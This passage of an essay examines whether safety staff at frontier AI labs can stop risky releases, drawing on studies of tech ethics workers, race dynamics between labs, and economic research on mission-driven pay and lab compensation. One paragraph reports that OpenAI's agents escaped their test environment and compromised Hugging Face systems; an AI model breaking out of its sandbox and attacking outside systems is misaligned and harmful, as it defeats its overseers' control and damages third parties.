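The arguments so far depend on what safety staff are like, or how the job changes them. On another view, who makes the decisions matters more. Suppose the researcher who found a flaw a week before a release reports it plainly. The executives read the report, believe it, and release the model on schedule because a rival is about to launch something similar. The flaw reaches the public even though nobody kept quiet about it or deceived themselves.

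Lab staff can be frank. After Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

He may not be unusual. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier labs and four who had left one. Those at the labs said they and their colleagues regularly discussed the prospect of AI improving itself, and that their companies encouraged this. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves. However, the interviewers had invited 182 people,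 and anyone afraid to talk would probably have declined. It is also easier to discuss a danger in general than to object to an imminent launch.

### Employees hired to look after ethics

Much of the research that supports this view is about an earlier group, the ethics staff at technology companies. They mostly dealt with unfair or intrusive products rather than catastrophes, and the studies are older than the labs' current safety rules. But their position was similar, because they could advise on a product while someone else had the power to launch it.

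Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, combined industry fieldwork with interviews of 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most were team leaders or senior staff with some formal responsibility for ethics. The researchers found that three assumptions limited what these people could do: that the industry's own talented staff are the best judges of its products, that technology can fix social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. The interviewees felt pressure to propose only measures that would not hurt revenue. A senior research leader said colleagues would ignore an ethics process they saw as a pointless roadblock, because nothing required them to follow it.

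Metcalf and colleagues saw no reason to doubt that people inside these companies meant well. But they thought the companies gave more resources to staff who worked fast and produced measurable results, which made it easier to fit in and harder to object. Years of proposing what the company will accept could also change what a person thinks is worth proposing, which would mean that authority is not all that matters.

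Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) show the lack of authority more clearly in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. Many of those they approached declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly and willing to help. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date, because ethics staff could not require a change and senior managers had little reason to delay a colleague's product for them.

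The companies' performance measures and constant reorganisations made things worse. Managers judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, which do not show the harm a team has prevented. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to prove that leaving the product alone would cost more than slowing it down, and never saw anyone do so. The same intern had three bosses in three months, which is a serious problem for people who get things done only through personal relationships.

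Ethics staff therefore relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. This approach works when the ethical choice also improves the product, but it is not much use when the right advice is to abandon the product.

Persuasion also puts the risk on the person doing it. An interviewee whom the researchers call Dave had started his company's work on AI ethics. He left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel products just before launch, with no protection if he did. Because no rule required launches to wait for a review, each objection was his personal decision to get in a colleague's way. A lack of authority can therefore also discourage people from speaking, which may weaken the view that staff speak freely but do not decide.

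Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied software engineers more generally. In mid-2022 they surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns they had experienced at work, then interviewed 21 of them. Small concerns were much easier to resolve than large ones. When one engineer raised a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, it led to a big investigation, because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. On another project, he warned that rounding off map coordinates could wrongly deny people insurance, and proposed a fix. The client refused, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer, at a payday lender, objected to payday lending itself. He thought nobody could really raise this concern, because it amounted to asking the founders to close the business.

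A safety researcher who wants a better filter on a model is much like the engineer who reported the crane fault. One who wants the company to stop building stronger models is closer to the payday lender's employee, although a lab that says its purpose is safety should find that request less absurd.

These engineers volunteered because they had concerns, and only one of those interviewed worked at a very large technology company at the time. The study therefore shows how objections fail, but not how often they fail at labs or anywhere else. Widder and colleagues concluded that training engineers to spot ethical problems does little good unless the engineers also have the power to get those problems fixed.

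Safety staff at frontier labs have some advantages over these employees. Their companies have written rules about dangerous abilities, and the leaders say publicly that they share the worry. But rules can make clear who decides without giving safety staff the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Anthropic's policy 75% on its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, though that version, like the current one, left the final decision to two executives. It gave the same version zero on whether the company has a management committee on risk that meets regularly.

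### Why an accepted warning may not stop a release

Executives who accept a warning still have to decide what to do about it, and their decision depends partly on their rivals. One executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company following rules that did not yet exist would put itself "at a disadvantage". A startup founder told Field and colleagues that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and that holding a model back is expensive.

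Suppose two labs each have a finished model that could help someone plan a serious attack, and the executives at both believe their safety staff about the danger. If one lab releases its model and the other holds back, the second loses customers to the first and prevents nothing, because the attacker can use the released model. If winning customers matters enough to each company, each will release whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term for the labs' situation in July 2026.

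An executive's argument that stopping alone would achieve nothing may hold for misuse, but it is weaker for accidents caused by the lab's own systems. If each of two labs has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster while testing a new model, the chance of at least one disaster is just under 4% (1 − 0.98² = 0.0396). If one lab stops, the chance falls to 2%, provided that its rival does not become more reckless in response.

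The argument also depends on a forecast of what the rival will do, and the people who make it benefit from a pessimistic one. If each lab expects the other to go ahead, both will go ahead and both will seem to have been right. Safety staff can come to believe the forecast too. Coxon said that researchers at the labs see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. It is then hard to tell an honest adviser whom the executives have overruled from one who has accepted the company's reasoning.

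Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want every lab to state publicly who inside it can stop a release, not just advise against one, and whether the decision would hold if competitors continued. The second part matters because a head of safety with a veto would face the same dilemma as the executives. A head of safety with no sales targets might weigh it differently, but would still have to consider what a rival would do next.

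Recent statements from people with power in the labs support this. According to *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in model capabilities and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday.

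If a chief executive accepts the warning but feels unable to act on it alone, the obstacle must be something other than the honesty of the safety staff. Amodei had already argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that government action binding everyone would have to accompany voluntary steps by companies. The US government has been reluctant. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury remark that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". But an executive also benefits from saying that only governments can slow the race, since this excuses the company from slowing down by itself.

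### When objections have worked

The best counterargument is that people without formal authority sometimes get their way. Widder and colleagues recorded several cases. An engineer working on hospital software thought that a rushed update would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. A researcher worried that a system for identifying faces would be used for surveillance. He steered the project towards checking whether two pictures show the same person by arguing that the team was too small for the harder task of identification. In another case, a client cancelled a project after a contractor resigned from it.

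These people had bargaining power, an argument that suited the company, or both. Others found that their employer hired a replacement. Safety researchers with rare skills should do better than most, especially if several of them object together. One of the engineers thought management would give way if it risked losing much of its staff.

A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described companies that went beyond persuasion and required an assessment at the start of a project. If the assessment found a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve the product. These interviewees mostly liked the system, and one said it caught problems that would otherwise have been missed. It gives employees influence that does not depend on their charm or courage. This supports the claim that authority matters, but not the claim that staff can never have it.

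The cases from frontier labs are harder to interpret. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. That is a substantial delay for a company in a race, and safety staff presumably did much of the work. But the figure comes from the company, and it does not show whether anyone's objection lengthened the delay or executives had planned it from the start.

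Axios reported that OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development in 2026 after its AI agents escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This counts against the strongest version of the competition argument, because a lab did stop some of its work while its rivals carried on. However, the pause does not clearly show that staff persuaded the company to stop. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand how much it mattered until an audit in July. The early failure was a misjudgment, so giving safety staff more authority would not have helped until someone recognised the danger.

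Staff may also have influenced the call for a slower pace. Lab employees published their letter on slowing AI development in July, and Amodei's essay came out only days after Hubinger's post. But the first reason Amodei gave was how fast AI had advanced since the summer, so the timing is weak evidence that staff influenced him.

There are probably other cases that outsiders have never heard of. Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies "rarely speak of products they chose not to launch", so the public record will undercount successful objections. Counting every cancelled or delayed release as a success would overcount them. Twelve of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues included the idea that labs would keep a model to themselves to protect their lead over competitors. A lab that does this still uses the model internally, and its safety staff may have had no part in the decision.

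### Three questions that divide the views

Even the view that authority matters most makes assumptions about the people involved. If safety staff had said nothing, a release on schedule would reveal little about who has power. Its disagreement with the other two views comes down to three questions about staff:

- What do they give up to do this work, and what do they stand to lose by objecting?
- Do they speak when they have a concern?
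- Do their conclusions shift towards what suits the employer?

People who favour working inside the labs expect committed staff to put the mission before money and to be able to afford to leave. Critics expect staff to have too much salary and equity at stake to leave, or even to disagree. Someone who thinks the outcome depends on who has authority can accept either view, but has to explain why staff with scarce skills do not threaten to leave in order to gain more say. One explanation would be that losing their jobs would cause them serious hardship. Some of the engineers in Widder's study felt unable to act because they had families to support, and one said that colleagues on work visas might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs.

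The authority view makes a sharper prediction about speech than the others do, namely that staff will give many candid warnings but change few decisions. Critics expect staff to soften their warnings or save them for later. Evidence on candour among ordinary software developers is discouraging. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 developers in a 2024 survey had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and that most engineers admit they would turn a blind eye when a job compromised them. Safety staff may well do better, because they are paid to raise problems.

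What to do next depends most on whether the employer's influence has changed the conclusions staff reach. If it hasn't, giving staff the power to stop a release could change what the labs do, but otherwise they would rarely use that power.

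## What workers give up in pay for a mission

A researcher who turns down a better-paid job to work on AI safety seems to care about safety. Economists call the pay that a worker gives up for an attractive feature of a job a compensating differential. The term also covers extra pay for an unattractive feature, such as danger. If workers accept less pay for a mission, employers who have one can hire more cheaply, and the amount workers give up gives some idea of how much they value the mission. Whether that amount also predicts independent judgment depends on what the workers thought they were getting in return.

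### A worker who shares the employer's mission

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) presents a simple model of how employers pay people who share their mission. One employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. Success is worth π to the employer. Apart from pay, it is worth θ to a worker who shares the mission and nothing to one who cares only about money. The worker chooses an effort level e, which is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit of effort reduces it by more than the last.

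The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage and adds a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. The worker has no savings, so the employer cannot fine them for failure.

Suppose a worker succeeds with probability e and gains b + θ from success, where b is a bonus and θ is what success is worth to the worker because of the mission. After subtracting e²/2 for the burden of effort, the worker expects to gain e(b + θ) − e²/2 on top of the fixed wage, which is largest when e = b + θ. Caring about the mission therefore produces as much effort as a bonus of the same size, and costs the employer nothing.

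Suppose a success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, and the employer pays a bonus b for it. Success happens with probability b + θ, so the employer's expected profit before the fixed wage is (π − b)(b + θ). A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer with less from each one. The employer's most profitable bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if the worker values success more than the employer does. This holds when the worker's other options are poor enough that the worker prefers this offer to them.

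When a worker's other options are good, the employer has to match them. The worker's total reward for success, in money and mission together, then depends on the outside market, and the employer can subtract θ from the part it pays in money. The table shows both situations for π = 0.6 and a fixed wage of zero, with the good options worth 0.125 to either worker.

| Worker | Other options | Bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected profit | Worker's expected gain |
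|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the mission (θ = 0.2) | Poor | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Cares only about pay (θ = 0) | Poor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Shares the mission (θ = 0.2) | Good | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Cares only about pay (θ = 0) | Good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

When outside options are poor, a worker who shares the mission gets a smaller bonus than one who doesn't, but earns it more often. Average bonus pay is 0.08 for the committed worker and 0.09 for the uncommitted one, a difference an outsider might miss. When outside options are good, the committed worker's discount is the full 0.2. A committed worker with good options gets the same bonus, 0.3, as an uncommitted worker with poor ones, so an outsider cannot tell from pay alone who cares about the mission.

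Besley and Ghatak also expect workers to end up with employers whose mission they share, because a well-matched worker and employer have more value to divide between them. Among organisations with a mission, those that pay the largest bonuses should then tend to get the least effort, if their workers' other options are similar. This is because organisations whose staff care less about the mission have more need of bonuses, which still make any given worker try harder.

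### A worker who doubts the employer's methods

A safety researcher may share a lab's stated aim of making AI safe and still doubt that building stronger models is the way to do it. Besley and Ghatak's definition of a mission allows for this, because it covers how an organisation works as well as what it does. They mention that doctors may disagree about the right way to treat patients. But their model represents such a disagreement only as a lower θ, the value the worker places on the project's success. The researcher then works less hard, gets a larger bonus, or moves to an employer whose methods suit them better.

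In the model, workers choose only how much effort to make, so a researcher cannot argue, refuse or warn anybody. More effort always makes the employer's project more likely to succeed. The model therefore leaves out the kind of person this debate is about, someone who shares the mission and thinks the best way to serve it is to stop the project.

One extension of the model comes closer by letting the mission vary. Besley and Ghatak use the example of a school that could be anything from secular (0) to highly religious (1). The value each side places on success falls by half the square of the distance between the mission and that side's ideal. Suppose the employer's ideal is 0.7 and the worker's is 0.3, and that success at their own ideals is worth 0.6 to the employer and 0.2 to the worker. If the employer insists on 0.7, the value of success to the worker, θ, falls to 0.12 and the employer's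 expected profit is about 0.13. If they settle on 0.5, θ is 0.18 and the expected profit rises to about 0.144, even though success is worth slightly less to the employer.

The employer therefore gains from compromising on the mission, provided that it can commit to the compromise. If it chooses the mission after hiring, it will choose its own ideal, and workers who expect this will care less from the start. Besley and Ghatak suggest that the danger of "mission drift" is a reason to have trustees who safeguard the mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust presumably exists partly for this reason, and it may help the company recruit people who would otherwise distrust the company.

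Committed staff can also influence an employer without saying anything. Suppose a new plan would raise the value of success to the employer from 0.6 to 0.65, but staff dislike it and their motivation, θ, would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The employer's expected profit would fall from 0.16 to about 0.14, so a sensible employer would drop the plan. This supports having committed people inside a lab, since executives who want their best work have to consider what would demoralise them.

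Staff have this influence only while they are hard to replace. Besley and Ghatak expect morale to fall when an organisation changes its mission, then recover as people who like the new mission take the jobs. An executive who can wait may therefore carry out the new plan and still end up with an enthusiastic workforce.

### How rewards can change the workers

The 2005 model takes each worker's motivation as fixed. In *Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, a preliminary draft, Besley and Ghatak (2016) let it change through contact with colleagues. Their workers are either motivated or selfish, and work in pairs that produce something only if both make an effort. Motivated workers always make an effort, while selfish workers do so only for a bonus that covers their cost of effort, c. Employers cannot tell the two types apart, so each employer offers everyone the same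 flat wage, with or without a bonus.

Paying each of the two workers a bonus of c guarantees output but costs the employer 2c. With a flat wage, the employer gets output only if both workers are motivated. If a share μ of all workers is motivated, the chance of this is μ², so a bonus is worth paying when the value of output is at least 2c/(1 − μ²). When half of all workers are motivated, firms will pay bonuses if their output is worth more than about 2.7c. This threshold rises to about 10.5c when nine in ten are motivated.

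Besley and Ghatak assume that motivated workers dislike bonuses because they would rather have their employer's trust. These workers are happier than their selfish colleagues in flat-wage firms and less happy in firms that pay bonuses. When two colleagues differ, each may become more like the other, and the happier type tends to spread. If the two differences in happiness are the same size, the motivated share will grow when fewer than half of all jobs pay bonuses and shrink when more than half do.

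As the share of motivated workers grows, more firms drop bonuses, which makes motivated workers happier still. The reverse happens when the share shrinks. The economy therefore has a tipping point, above which everyone eventually becomes motivated and below which nobody does. Highly productive firms prefer bonuses, so the tipping point is higher in a more productive economy.

Critics of the labs could use this model to describe another way a job might change people. If the people who do well at a company are the ones who care least about its mission, researchers may come to care less too, without anyone persuading them that it is unimportant. But the result depends heavily on motivated workers disliking bonuses. If they are still happier than selfish workers when they receive one, motivation spreads whatever employers pay. The model also describes a whole economy rather than one company,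 and it is unclear whether staff would see the shares that AI labs give them as a sign of distrust, since shares reward the company's success rather than one person's task.

### What scientists pay to publish

Some of the best evidence on pay and motivation concerns scientists who want to publish their results, as many safety researchers do. Comparing salaries at firms that allow publishing with salaries at firms that forbid it can hide how much pay these scientists give up, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose a brilliant biologist turns down $110,000 at a firm that forbids publishing to earn $90,000 at one that allows it, while an average biologist earns $60,000 at a firm that forbids it. Publishing will appear to go with higher pay, although the brilliant biologist gave up $20,000 for it.

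Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared different job offers made to the same person. He surveyed PhD biologists looking for permanent research jobs in 1998 and 1999, many of them finishing a postdoctoral post. The main sample of 66 people had received 166 offers, with an average salary of a little over $60,000. Among offers to the same person, those from firms that allowed publishing paid 25% less on average. The discount did not appear when Stern compared offers across people.

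The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on the few offers, fewer than one in ten, that did not allow publishing. Other answers in the survey suggest the same pattern, though. Stern asked people to rank their own offers on several qualities, and only 16 of the 53 who did so ranked their best-paid offer first for freedom to choose their own projects.

Individuals can also differ widely from the average. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, but over a third of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry would give it up without extra pay. People who wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society required more pay to give up publishing, while those who cared more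 about money required less.

These answers were about hypothetical jobs, whereas Stern's biologists had real offers, so respondents may have misjudged what they would do. The two results are still compatible, because a firm that bans publishing can fill its posts with people who do not mind, and may not have to pay them extra. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) had already found that PhD students who preferred industry to academia had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary and access to resources.

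A lab that banned its safety staff from publishing might therefore find willing applicants at the same salary, and get a team less likely to complain about the ban. But the team would probably be weaker. Candidates who thought highly of their own ability, or had trained at leading institutions, put a higher price on publishing. They were also more expensive to hire when publishing was allowed.

How much extra pay scientists want for giving up publishing also depends on why they want to publish. For *The Price of Silence* (2011), Roach and Sauermann asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms that differed in what they let their scientists publish. Those who saw publishing mainly as a way to get a better job wanted less compensation for giving it up than those who wanted to advance science. This makes sense, because money makes up for a lost career advantage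 better than it makes up for a discovery that nobody gets to read.

### Lower pay at greener employers

Swedish records let researchers look for similar pay discounts across a whole labour market. For *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (2020, last revised July 2026), Krueger, Metzger and Wu asked 300 people in an online survey to rate how environmentally sustainable economic sectors seemed. They then compared the pay of men in the Swedish private sector from 2001 to 2017. They focused on men because military enlistment tests had scored their reasoning and qualities such as persistence, which researchers can rarely account for.

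Men in the most sustainable fifth of sectors earned about 8.4% less than men in other sectors who worked in the same occupation and year, lived in the same municipality, and had similar skills, education and experience. The gap was 12.7% in occupations that exist in almost every sector. For example, IT specialists earned about 9.8% less in sustainable sectors, and human resources staff about 18.6% less. Teachers in Sweden earn roughly 30% less than otherwise similar workers, and social workers roughly 20% less.

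Krueger and colleagues also followed people who moved between sustainable and other sectors. The same person earned about 5.1% less when working in a sustainable sector. Among people who never moved, those in sustainable sectors earned 9.7% less than those in other sectors. The gap may be larger because people who stay care more about the environment, but the comparison cannot prove this, since nobody can observe what they would have earned in the other kind of sector.

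Lower pay might also buy something other than a clean conscience. The researchers tested two of the likeliest possibilities:

- **Better careers.** The gap was between 7.3% and 9.5% at every age they checked from 30 to 55. Pay rose somewhat faster in sustainable sectors, but after more than ten years with the same employer people there still earned about 4% less.
- **Shorter hours.** Full-time staff in sustainable sectors were less likely to work under 40 hours a week than full-time staff elsewhere.

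A harder problem is that the survey may partly have picked out the caring professions. The sectors that people rated as most sustainable included social work, education, health care and recreation, along with recycling. Many people take jobs in these sectors to help others, and some of the sectors may pay badly for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. When Krueger and colleagues used greenhouse gas emissions instead of the survey, the wage gap was about 6%. But in sectors that had low emissions and did not seem sustainable to the public, the gap was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This could also be because workers respond to a sector's reputation rather than its emissions.

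Comparisons within a single industry are less open to this objection. Staff at the firm with the best environmental rating in its industry earned about 4.1% less than others in the industry. Pay was about 1.5% higher in years when a firm attracted new bad publicity over its environmental, social or governance record. This suggests that employers with damaged reputations have to pay more to keep people, although the increase might also reflect bonuses for dealing with the crisis. If the same is true of AI labs, a reputation for safety lowers their salary costs, which gives them a reason to protect that reputation as well as safety itself.

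The discount shrinks as pay rises. It was 16.3% at the 5th percentile of pay but only 3.3% at the 95th, and senior AI researchers have more in common with the higher-paid group. A small percentage of a very large salary may still be a lot of money, but the Swedish figures offer little support for assuming that highly paid people usually make large sacrifices for an employer's values. The records also did not show what any of these workers cared about, so the motive behind the discount remains an inference.

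### Employers that advertise their good works

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two experiments on websites where people find short jobs, changing what workers knew about an employer while keeping the job the same. In the first, 434 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where tasks take a few minutes, applied to a company that Burbano had invented. Only some of them read about its charitable giving.

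All of them then stated which payments, from nothing to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task. Burbano picked a payment at random, and only those who had said they would accept it could do the task. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, because asking for more than they needed could lose them work without raising their pay.

Workers who had read about the charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, about 12% less than the 15.8 cents the others asked for, though the difference was only marginally significant. The response was much stronger among workers with perfect ratings from previous employers. They asked for about 7 cents more than other workers when they had not read about the charity, but less than 1 cent more when they had. The size of this effect is uncertain because only about two dozen of the workers who had not read about the charity had perfect ratings.

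The second experiment used a real start-up that was hiring on Elance, a site for freelancers where jobs typically pay hundreds of dollars. Applicants who learned about the company's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same job than applicants who didn't. They were competing for one short job, so they would not have to live on the lower pay for years.

Survey answers in Burbano's first experiment suggest that workers may have accepted lower pay because they took the company's charitable giving as a sign that it was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. The answers gave less support to Burbano's expectation that workers might accept less because a generous employer made the work feel more meaningful. Workers with perfect ratings also responded most to messages that just described the giving, rather than those that let them help choose the charity. Even a completely selfish person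 would want a fair employer, so accepting lower pay from a company with good values does not prove that the worker shares them.

In *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (2019), Burbano found that a message about charitable giving made gig workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who already cared about helping others. In a further experiment, Burbano found that such a message made people feel closer to the employer, especially those who had previously felt distant.

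If Kwak is right about the influence of group identity, a lab's mission could both attract people who worry about AI and make them more receptive to the lab's own view of the danger. Burbano's experiments do not establish the second effect. People who feel close to their employer do not necessarily excuse its mistakes, and may mind more when it behaves badly.

### What a pay cut reveals about a person

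Suppose a researcher takes a job at $300,000 after turning down similar work at $400,000. When making the choice, the researcher must have thought the job's other features were worth at least $100,000 a year, and possibly far more. The choice does not show which features mattered. They could include the mission, clever colleagues, prestige, permission to publish or the hope of a better job in three years.

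Sauermann and Roach point out that scientists who accept lower pay because publishing will help their careers may later want higher pay or leave for another job. Those who accept it because they want to advance science should be more reliable. Neither an employer nor a member of the public deciding whom to trust can tell the two groups apart by salary alone.

High pay is also hard to interpret, because a committed researcher whom several companies want can have both the mission and a large salary, as in the third row of the table. Finding out whether someone sacrificed pay requires knowing the best offer they turned down, which is why Stern needed several offers for each biologist. So it means little that a lab researcher earns more than a university lecturer or got a raise when moving from a charity.

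Knowing that a researcher took a pay cut for the mission is not enough to predict what they will do in a conflict with their employer. Imagine two researchers who each give up $100,000 a year to join the same lab. One wants to prevent an AI catastrophe and thinks this lab is the best place to do that now. The other wants to be part of the company that prevents one. While the company behaves well, they will probably work equally hard and say much the same things. If it then releases a model over the safety team's objections, the first researcher has a reason to protest, while the second has a reason to look for evidence that the release was fine.

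The first researcher may not protest either. When they took the job, they were choosing between two salaries, but in a dispute they might lose their unvested shares and their friends at work. They might also fall into Thomson's "effectiveness" trap and stay quiet to save their influence for later. Because they gave up a lot to join, they may find it painful to admit that the lab was the wrong choice.

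Besley and Ghatak's model suggests that commitment can make it harder to risk dismissal. Two workers in the table have poor options. If losing the job left them with nothing, the one who shares the mission would lose 0.08 and the other 0.045, because the committed worker would also lose the satisfaction of the work. With good options, neither would lose anything by leaving. On this reasoning, safety staff's freedom to object depends more on having other options than on how much they care about the mission.

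None of these studies examined how workers behaved in a dispute with their employer. To learn whether a sacrifice predicts independence, researchers would have to record what people turned down when they joined and what they said they would object to, then see who objected when the employer did one of those things. If the people who had given up the most were also the most likely to object, a pay cut would be good evidence of independence.

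## Pay, shares and the cost of leaving an AI lab

Safety staff at frontier labs rarely make the kind of sacrifice that a Swedish teacher or social worker makes. Some have turned down more money from a rival company, but most probably earn far more than they could at a university, a charity or a government agency. These two comparisons are easy to confuse. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year at a lab, having left a charity that paid $150,000 and turned down $3 million from a competitor. Turning down the competitor cost $2 million a year, which suggests that something about the lab matters more to the researcher than the extra money. But if the researcher later decides that no company should be building these models, returning to the charity would mean an 85% pay cut.

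### What the labs pay

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay: $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs, and more than $30 million for the biggest stars. The $1 million figure comes from data on two grades at OpenAI, so it is not specific to safety staff.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the estimate is about the right size. The company spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is about $595,000 over six months for each of the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. The true average was probably higher, because a growing company would have had fewer people earlier in the year. But the total covers everyone from researchers to sales staff,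 and personnel costs usually include more than pay.

Advertised salaries understate total pay because they leave out shares. In August 2026, Anthropic was offering staff software engineers a base salary of $320,000 to $405,000 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). OpenAI advertised a base salary of more than $500,000 for a head of preparedness. These jobs differ too much in seniority to show whether labs pay less for safety work than for other work. A safety researcher with strong machine-learning skills could presumably switch to building models, which limits how much less a lab can pay for safety work.

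Charities and government agencies have no shares to give, so they would have to pay about a million dollars in salary to match what the typical lab researcher earns. Universities are already losing researchers to industry. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cite a model based on data from nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Each move leaves fewer people outside the companies with the skills to check insiders' conclusions.

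Labs have commercial reasons to pay this much, so high pay alone does not show that they are buying agreement. Epoch AI points to the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability lead to huge differences in pay. Because close to a billion people use ChatGPT and a shortage of computing power limits how many experiments a lab can run, a researcher who is slightly better at choosing experiments can be worth far more than a colleague. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. A company that pays partly to keep such secrets will worry about what its staff say in public, whatever it thinks of their opinions on safety.

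### Turning down Meta

In the summer of 2025, Meta was reportedly offering researchers at rival labs signing bonuses of $100 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that far fewer people had left for Meta from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, also quotes his explanation that his staff truly believed in the mission.

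Amodei did not say how many people had received offers or how many had refused, and he was competing for the same recruits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly boasted that none of his best people had accepted so far, although at least seven OpenAI employees had gone to Meta. An executive whose staff are being poached has an obvious reason to say the best ones stayed.

Anthropic employees also had a financial reason to stay. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion when Amodei was speaking, $183 billion a month later, and about $1.5 trillion at its stock-market listing in November 2026, roughly 24 times the August 2025 figure. An employee with $5 million in shares in August 2025 would have had about $120 million at the listing if the company had issued no new shares. It did issue new shares, so the real gain was smaller, but it may still have come close to what Meta was offering.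 Nobody could have been sure of this in advance, but an employee who expected even part of it could have turned down Meta without caring about the mission.

Researchers may also have had doubts about Meta itself. Several of its prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Top researchers told Axios they care deeply about computing power, influence over what gets built, and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Someone could refuse $100 million for any of these reasons without having any particular view about safety.

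### Who stays

The other evidence from 2025 comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analysed hiring in the technology industry. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports the share of employees hired over the previous two years who were still there:

| Company | Still employed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
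| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one.

Anthropic's retention rate is only two percentage points higher than DeepMind's, and DeepMind belongs to Google, which few people would join mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe. DeepMind's retention may be high partly because leaving is difficult. It reportedly imposed contracts that stopped some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, while still paying them.

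Fast growth can raise a simple retention rate as well, because new recruits have had little time to quit. If two companies each lose a fifth of their recruits every year, one where everyone joined six months ago will still have about 89% of them (0.8^0.5), while one where everyone joined eighteen months ago will have about 72% (0.8^1.5). That gap is as large as the one between Anthropic and Meta, even though people at the two imaginary companies are equally likely to leave.

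Anthropic's reputation for safety appears to have attracted some of the engineers who moved there from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. But Nolan also mentions Anthropic's popularity with software developers, its flexible working arrangements and the autonomy it gives researchers. SignalFire's figures cover employees and engineers in general, so they may not describe safety staff.

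By the summer of 2026, Amodei seemed less sure about people's motives. An unnamed source told Axios that he was privately concerned about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. This is only one person's account, but it is not something a company would say to attract staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* describes how people online responded by pointing out that his own company paid the most.

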